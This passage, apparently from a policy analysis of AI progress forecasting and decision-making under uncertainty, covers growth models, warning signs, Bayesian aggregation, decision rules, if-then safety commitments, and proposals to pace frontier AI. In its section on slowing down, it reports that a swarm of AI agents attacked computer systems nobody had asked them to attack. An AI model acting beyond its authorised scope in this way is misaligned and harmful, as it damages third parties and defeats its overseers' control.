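So the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining until $t^*$. An observer who waits for the rate to double uses up half of that time, whatever the value of $p$, and one who waits for a tenfold rise uses up 90%. If $t^*$ were four years away, the rate would double after two years. If checking and publishing the measurement then took six months, 18 months would remain.

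Real growth would depart from this curve before $t^*$. Ord's curve, $\dot{A} = kA\log A$, has no such date, but delay is still a problem there because each extra year of waiting brings more growth than the year before.

A plateau in AI progress is easy to see once it has lasted a while, but a new method can end it at any time. Suppose breakthroughs that restart progress arrive at random, once every four years on average. Any two-year period would then have a 61% chance of passing without one. If a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that breakthroughs have stopped for good, two years without one raises it to only 62%. Eight years raises it to 88%, but a single breakthrough would reduce it to zero.

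A few well-designed experiments might show that one method is exhausted, but the claim that progress has stopped for good is much harder to support. The researchers who thought in late 2024 that AI was levelling off had this problem.

### Will there be a clear warning?

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that nobody should wait for an unmistakable sign that AGI is near. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially safe because everyone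 knows that everyone else has heard it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to show signs of progress but give no clear warning that would make people agree advanced AI was near. People can explain away each achievement. After Deep Blue won at chess, many concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough may not see it coming either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

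Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, and said scores would not rise from the 50s or 60s to 80 or 90%. Within months a new result reached about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress.

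The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because Yudkowsky chose them for their surprising endings. As he concedes, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was decades away. Wright and Fermi also had no equivalent of METR's chart to extend. People who think gradual progress gives usable warnings can point out that time horizons have risen publicly for years, with each new model somewhat ahead of the last. Governments and companies can watch such a trend without agreeing on what AGI is.

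The trend has been informative, but it has also given too little warning. In March 2025, METR's seven-month doubling time implied that time horizons would grow 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but they grew about sixfold. Gradual progress may also end just when warnings matter most. Ord notes that self-improvement could produce larger jumps between releases, which would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. The view that warnings will be usable is therefore most plausible if growth is steady, so using it to dismiss acceleration is circular.

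A reader's comment under the essay adds a case where observation can't improve the forecast. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on one chance discovery, its expected date will stay equally far away until that discovery happens. If progress depends on many small improvements, as much of AI research seems to, the expected date can get closer over time.

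Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would persist has held so far, since surveys still produce dates decades apart. His point about embarrassment looks weaker, because leading scientists and company founders now sign papers saying that AI may soon automate most AI research. He did allow that such talk might become acceptable very shortly before AGI arrived. If several more years pass without AGI, that part of his account will look wrong.

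The two sides are partly talking about different things. Gradual progress can provide evidence, but evidence alone doesn't make people act together, as an alarm must. People could build something closer to an alarm by agreeing in advance on a measurement and a threshold. Many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but without a number, people can dispute whether it has been crossed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. It also calls the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose lagging proxies, so even an agreed threshold could give a late warning.

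### One number, a range or an average

A forecaster who gives sustained acceleration a single probability, such as 20%, can update it by Bayes' rule, and other people can later score it. But a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance. After three heads in a row, the first person should hardly change their estimate, while the second might reasonably raise theirs to 80% if they initially considered every possible bias of the coin equally likely. To show how firm a forecast is, its author also has to say what evidence would change it, and by how much.

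A range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, shows ignorance more openly than a single number. The forecaster updates every value in the range, so 20–60% becomes 23–64% after one of the weak results described above and 61–90% after ten independent ones. This avoids false precision, but the ends of the range can be as arbitrary as a single number. Nobody has a standard way to score a range, and a very wide one is useless. Someone who starts with 0–100% will still have 0–100% after any amount of ordinary evidence, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

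Averaging over models makes the reasons for a forecast explicit. If $w_i$ is the weight of model $M_i$, the probability of an outcome $O$ is

$$P(O) = \sum_i w_i \, P(O \mid M_i)$$

Genewein and colleagues recommend combining several models, using statistically sound weights, and running simulations to find the thresholds at which the scenarios diverge. They also want procedures for updating the models' plausibility as data arrive. A weighted average is less fragile than a forecast from a single model, and it shows which disagreements between models matter.

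Averaging across models works only for probabilities. Suppose that of two equally credible models, one predicts that effective compute will grow threefold a year and the other predicts tenfold. Over ten years, those rates give growth by factors of about 59,000 and 10 billion. The average is about 5 billion, which comes almost entirely from the faster model. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or faster growth, a mean or median prediction may give decision-makers very little information.

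Weighting the models is also difficult. Past data can do little to distinguish models that differ mainly in where growth stops. Models can also share assumptions. Tadepalli notes that Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and the AI Futures Project all used growth models in the style of Jones. Treating them as independent would give Jones's assumptions triple weight.

The worst case is that every model on the list is wrong. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and then an event occurs that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first model and 1 in 100,000 under the second. Bayes' rule now gives the first model 99% of the weight, even though its prediction was also poor. Reserving some weight for "none of these" helps. If that option started with 5% of the weight and gave the event a 1 in 20 chance, it would now have 84%. But the 1 in 20 has to be a guess, because nobody can calculate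 what an unknown model would have predicted.

The best compromise for the four outcomes is probably to average the models' probabilities, publish the highest and lowest figures from individual models beside the average, and reserve some probability for paths that no model describes. Other people can then score the average, and the spread shows them how much it depends on the choice of model. If the models agree only because they share an equation, the spread will be too narrow, and a forecaster should use judgement to widen it.

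## Choosing what to do before the answer is known

Governments and companies have to make decisions about machine intelligence before anyone knows how far or how fast it can grow. Researchers call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities. They have proposed several decision rules for such situations, and these can lead to different choices in the same case.

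An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose AI will grow either slowly, which causes no loss, or rapidly, which causes a loss of 20. A government can cut the loss from rapid growth to 8 by preparing in advance. The table gives the total loss, including the cost of preparing, when that cost is 1 and when it is 10.

| What the government does | Slow growth | Rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 |
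| Prepares at a price of 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Prepares at a price of 10 | 10 | 18 |

### Expected value

The standard rule is to multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results and choose the action with the smallest total. If $p$ is the probability of rapid growth and $c$ the price, preparing is better when

$$c + 8p < 20p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{12}$$

At a price of 1, the threshold is 1/12, or about 8%. At a price of 10, it is 10/12, or about 83%.

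Someone who gives rapid growth a 10% chance and someone who gives it 80% would both pay 1 to prepare, so people can disagree widely about the odds and still support cheap measures. At a price of 5, preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of rapid growth is above 42%, so the same two people would decide differently. At 10, the government should prepare only if rapid growth is very likely, and forecasters can't agree on whether it is. Bengio argues for regulating at once because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, which is a good reason to adopt cheap measures but can't justify expensive ones.

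The thresholds also depend on the estimated losses. If preparing cut the loss from rapid growth only to 16, the government should pay 1 only if $p$ were above 25%.

### Precaution and regret

Other rules don't use probabilities. Strict precaution means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of doing nothing is 20, and preparing lowers it to 9 or 18, depending on the price, so the government prepares in both cases. It would pay anything below 12, just as it would if rapid growth were certain.

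This rule's recommendation depends on which outcomes people count as possible. Suppose someone points out that the preparation might put too much power in one agency's hands, with a loss of 25. The worst outcome of preparing is then worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing, so the rule forbids preparing even at a price of 1, however unlikely that outcome is.

Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the loss from an action minus the smallest loss available in that outcome, and the rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If preparing costs 1, the largest regret is 1 from preparing and 11 from doing nothing, so the government prepares. If preparing costs 10, the largest regrets are 10 and 2, so it does nothing.

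With two actions and two outcomes, this rule amounts to giving each outcome a 50% chance, because the government prepares whenever the price is below 6. Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the government facing a price of 10 could also halt AI research, losing a total of 12 if growth would have been slow and 9 if it would have been rapid. The largest regret is now 11 for doing nothing, 10 for preparing and 12 for halting. The government therefore prepares, although it would have done nothing if halting had not been an option.

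### Testing plans against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, start from a different question. They ask which present actions would serve people's long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the future will bring. Their method, robust decision making, goes roughly like this:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertainties and the ways to judge success.
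2. Let a computer work out how each action performs in hundreds or more combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the combinations in which an action does badly.
4. Change the action to deal with them, and test it again.

A small version of the example has 32 possible futures. Growth is slow or rapid, the loss from unprepared rapid growth is 10, 20, 30 or 40, and preparing prevents 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of that loss. An action is acceptable if its regret is at most 3. If preparing itself causes a loss of 1, it is acceptable in all 32 futures, and not preparing is acceptable in 19. If preparing causes a loss of 10, it is acceptable in only 11, and not preparing is acceptable in 26.

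These counts aren't probabilities. Half of the futures have slow growth only because the list contains two speeds, and a different tolerance for regret would change the totals. The list is useful because it shows when the six failures occur. Refusing to pay 10 is a serious mistake only if growth is rapid and preparing would have prevented a loss of more than 13. People who will never agree on $p$ can still study how much loss the preparation would prevent.

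### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to build on a natural area whose future value is unknown. They showed that, because building can be postponed but not undone, the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

In the AI example, suppose the government can wait for signs of rapid growth before it pays the 10, if it spends 1 now on legal and technical groundwork. If growth is slow, it loses only 1. If growth is rapid, it loses 1 + 10 + 8 = 19, which is 1 less than if it had done nothing. Groundwork is better than doing nothing if $p$ is above 50%, and better than preparing at once if $p$ is below 90%. A government that gives rapid growth a 60% chance would therefore refuse to pay 10 today but would pay for the groundwork.

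This analysis assumes that the signs of rapid growth always appear in time. If they do so in only 60% of cases, the groundwork is worthwhile only when the probability of rapid growth is above 83%. But at that level it is better to prepare at once, so the option is worthless. A 40% chance of a late warning is plausible, because a self-sustaining acceleration may become obvious only when little time is left.

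In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in ways to adjust. Their example from climate policy is a "safety valve", which makes sure that emissions fall but caps the cost of reducing them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the law firm Wiggin, the Report finds it plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau before 2030, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Meanwhile, AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but if they act on too little, they may waste effort or lock in rules that don't work. The Report doesn't choose between acting and waiting, and Australia's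 Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that it makes no specific policy recommendations.

In the example, the dilemma is mild at a price of 1, where acting too early wastes 1 and waiting too long costs an extra 11. It is hard at a price of 10, where acting too early wastes 10 and waiting too long costs an extra 2. Part of the solution is therefore to break large measures into parts and do the cheap parts first.

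MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some preparation can't wait. They imagine a century of technological change in ten years, with people thinking no faster than before. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but some agreements are feasible only beforehand. For example, the parties may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

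The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and researchers checked, matches the timing of each policy to a kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells those systems. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses. But retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job take years to set up, so a government has to start on them in advance, as with the groundwork in the example.

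They add that if the shortest forecasts are right and AGI arrives within one to four years, much of this preparation won't be ready. That favours measures which work quickly, even if slower ones would protect people better.

### Measurement and disclosure

Genewein and colleagues call tracking how far AI automates AI research a "relatively modest measure" and think its benefits could be disproportionately large for its cost. To check this in the example, suppose the government could learn for certain whether growth will be rapid and still have time to prepare at a price of 10. If growth will be rapid, knowing this would lower the government's loss from 20 to 18, a saving of 2. The measurement is therefore worth 1 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.2 when $p$ is 10%.

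So measurement may not be worth its cost to any single decision-maker. But every government, company and investor can use the same figures, so the total benefit grows with the number of users while the cost of collecting the data stays almost the same. Each company, though, bears any harm from its own disclosures. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate because of competition and possible regulation, and suggest joint commitments or information-sharing agreements that a government helps to arrange.

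### Promises that depend on a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a costly step if a stated condition is met. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how AI companies use them. Anthropic has numbered safety levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind has critical capability levels. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company must strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model.

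Such promises appeal to people with very different forecasts. Someone who thinks the condition is decades away expects to have to do nothing for years, and someone who thinks it is close gets protection when it matters. But the promises may be harder to keep than to make.

Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards shows the problem. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Mengesha describes a related clause that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

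Like the climate safety valve, these clauses limit how much the company can lose by keeping its promise. But a little extra carbon dioxide does only slightly more harm, while safeguards may matter most during a race between AI developers. The company argues that a pause by one developer protects nobody if less careful ones overtake it. That may be true, but it would mean the original promise was weaker than it sounded.

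Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, no incident had triggered the delay, and the company described its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. No rule required the delay, and nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped one that might have. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, but rivals and governments can't plan around a decision that the company may reverse.

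Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI matched the promise, but Anthropic has only partly kept it. According to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both companies let evaluators in but withheld full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their if-then plans in advance. They could post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. In the example, a company that has promised to pay 10 saves 10 by breaking its promise, so a bond below 10 wouldn't change its decision unless the damage to its reputation made up the difference.

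Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers, such as AI doing more than half of AI research, but only as prompts to reassess a plan. They advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Critics can always argue that a threshold was badly chosen once a model has crossed it. But if the response is left open, people have committed only to holding a meeting, where they will face the same pressure that led Anthropic to revise its pledge.

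### Building the means to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further and argues that developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. His second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

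He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, without halting training. He wants embedded evaluators first, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. His essay links to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which is part of the same effort to make a slowdown possible before the world needs one.

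Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the ones they had. They can from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The argument matches Arrow and Fisher's reasoning that delay is valuable to the extent that people learn during it. Critics can test it fairly by checking whether safety research advances noticeably in the time gained.

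*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns the idea into principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on using AI to build AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is comparable to Amodei's extra year or two. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

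A waiting period also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out singular growth. The length of the wait still matters. If each round improved capability by 10% and took no time beyond the wait, capability would grow about 12-fold a year with 14-day waits and 1.5-fold with 90-day waits. The rule limits the number of rounds but not the gain from each, so one unusually large step could still get through. Amodei's fifth principle addresses this by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but according to Diario TI he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

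Häggström would rather stop altogether. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 is not enough. The Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

The comparison with fog suits the strict precautionary rule because it counts only one outcome, falling into the canyon. Slowing down makes sense if the driver can see a little way ahead and brake in time. People dispute whether AI developers can do the same, and the misbehaviour of agents in July suggests that they can't always. But a complete stop gives up more than any other measure, so expected value justifies it only if the probability of disaster is high or the loss would be enormous.

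### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They don't think anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to AI catastrophes, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own view is wrong. This approach is close to robust decision making.

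They mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Email providers can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

Many of these measures pay even if AI progress is slow. Suppose the preparation in the example also prevents a loss of $b$ from ordinary accidents and crime when growth is slow. Then the threshold becomes

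$$p > \frac{c-b}{12-b}$$

If the price and the benefit $b$ are both 1, the government should prepare no matter how likely it thinks rapid growth is. If the price is 10, a benefit of 6 lowers the threshold from 83% to 67%.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such policies make society more fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model could do damage everywhere and defenders would have fewer tools. People who expect rapid growth answer that defences take time to install. Hospitals and water companies often need months or years to replace their software, and an AI system that improves several-fold in that time might get past the new defences. Both points can be right, the first if growth is slow and the second if it is rapid. Much resilience work is a sensible first step for people on either side, though they disagree about whether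 to do more.

### What delay costs

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 10 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1-in-800 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone has the same expected number of deaths. A year's delay would therefore reduce expected deaths overall if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

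This reply is strong only if the delay makes AI safer. A year's delay in which nobody learns anything loses as many lives as a useful one, without saving any. The harm also depends on what people delay. A waiting period like Anthropic's applies only to research on future models, so doctors and scientists can go on using existing ones.

### Small chances of enormous losses

The same arithmetic can justify almost any spending if the assumed losses are large enough. If the losses in the example were a thousand times larger, 20,000 without preparation and 8,000 with it, the government should pay 10 whenever the probability of rapid growth was above 1 in 1,200. But nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Sarma and colleagues warn that appealing to catastrophic tail risks can justify every additional unit of spending on safety.

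Ignoring all small probabilities would be no better. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 1 in 1,200 chance of happening, there is an 8% chance that at least one will happen. Someone who dismissed them one by one would miss this combined risk.

A better reply is to apply the same arithmetic to the harm a safety measure might do. The measure may also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by handing the lead to a reckless developer. If nobody has evidence that it prevents more disasters than it causes, the enormous numbers cancel out. The decision then depends on evidence about whether the measure raises or lowers the risk, which is often easier to get than the probability itself.

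Cheap preparation can be justified without extreme numbers or an appeal to human extinction. Forecasters in METR's pilot survey gave a probability of 8–20% to a somewhat different kind of rapid growth, and probabilities of this size are around or above the threshold of 1/12.

### Precautions that do harm

Sarma and colleagues list ways regulation can backfire. Compliance may be too expensive for small companies but not for large ones, restrictions on open models concentrate power in a few developers, and rules can hamper defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

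A pause can also create a risk that progress will jump when it ends. If chip factories kept working through a one-year halt to large training runs, and spending kept growing as it has, developers would restart with almost four times as much computing power.

Another worry is political power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who says that Amodei's plan fails if the regulator fails. He also thinks that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let them keep competitors out of the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the slowdown is winning the race.

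The usual reply is that regulators can design rules to limit these harms. Amodei would exempt smaller companies and let states pass stricter laws. The exemption protects a start-up only until it catches up, which is when Le Pogam's objection matters. Karpf's doubt is a reason for governments to set the pace, and Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Rules that expire unless legislators renew them would also help, because a mistaken rule would do less harm.

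### Rivals who do not slow down

One developer's restraint can achieve very little in this race. Amodei calls his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These leads limit what a slowdown can achieve. If a company three months ahead stops completely and its rivals carry on as before, the most capable model arrives at most three months later. If every American company stopped, China would catch up in 6 to 12 months. So by Amodei's figures, a slowdown can't gain an extra year or two unless China joins it or the United States can slow Chinese developers. He wants to slow them by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Indian Express'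 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to make it harder to steal or copy American models. A slowdown would gain more time than these figures imply, because developers who learn by copying the leader would slow down somewhat if the leader did.

Governments have given mixed signals. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet the United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would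 reduce misuse, but it wouldn't slow a loop that runs inside the companies.

The best answer to the problem of rivals is a conditional offer, in which each party slows down if the others do and can check that they have. This requires verification, which is why embedded evaluators come first in Amodei's plan, and some agreement on where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. Each player expected the others to give too little. If AI developers behave like these players, a measurement that narrowed down the dangerous level of capability would improve forecasts and also give each developer a reason to expect the others to stop there.
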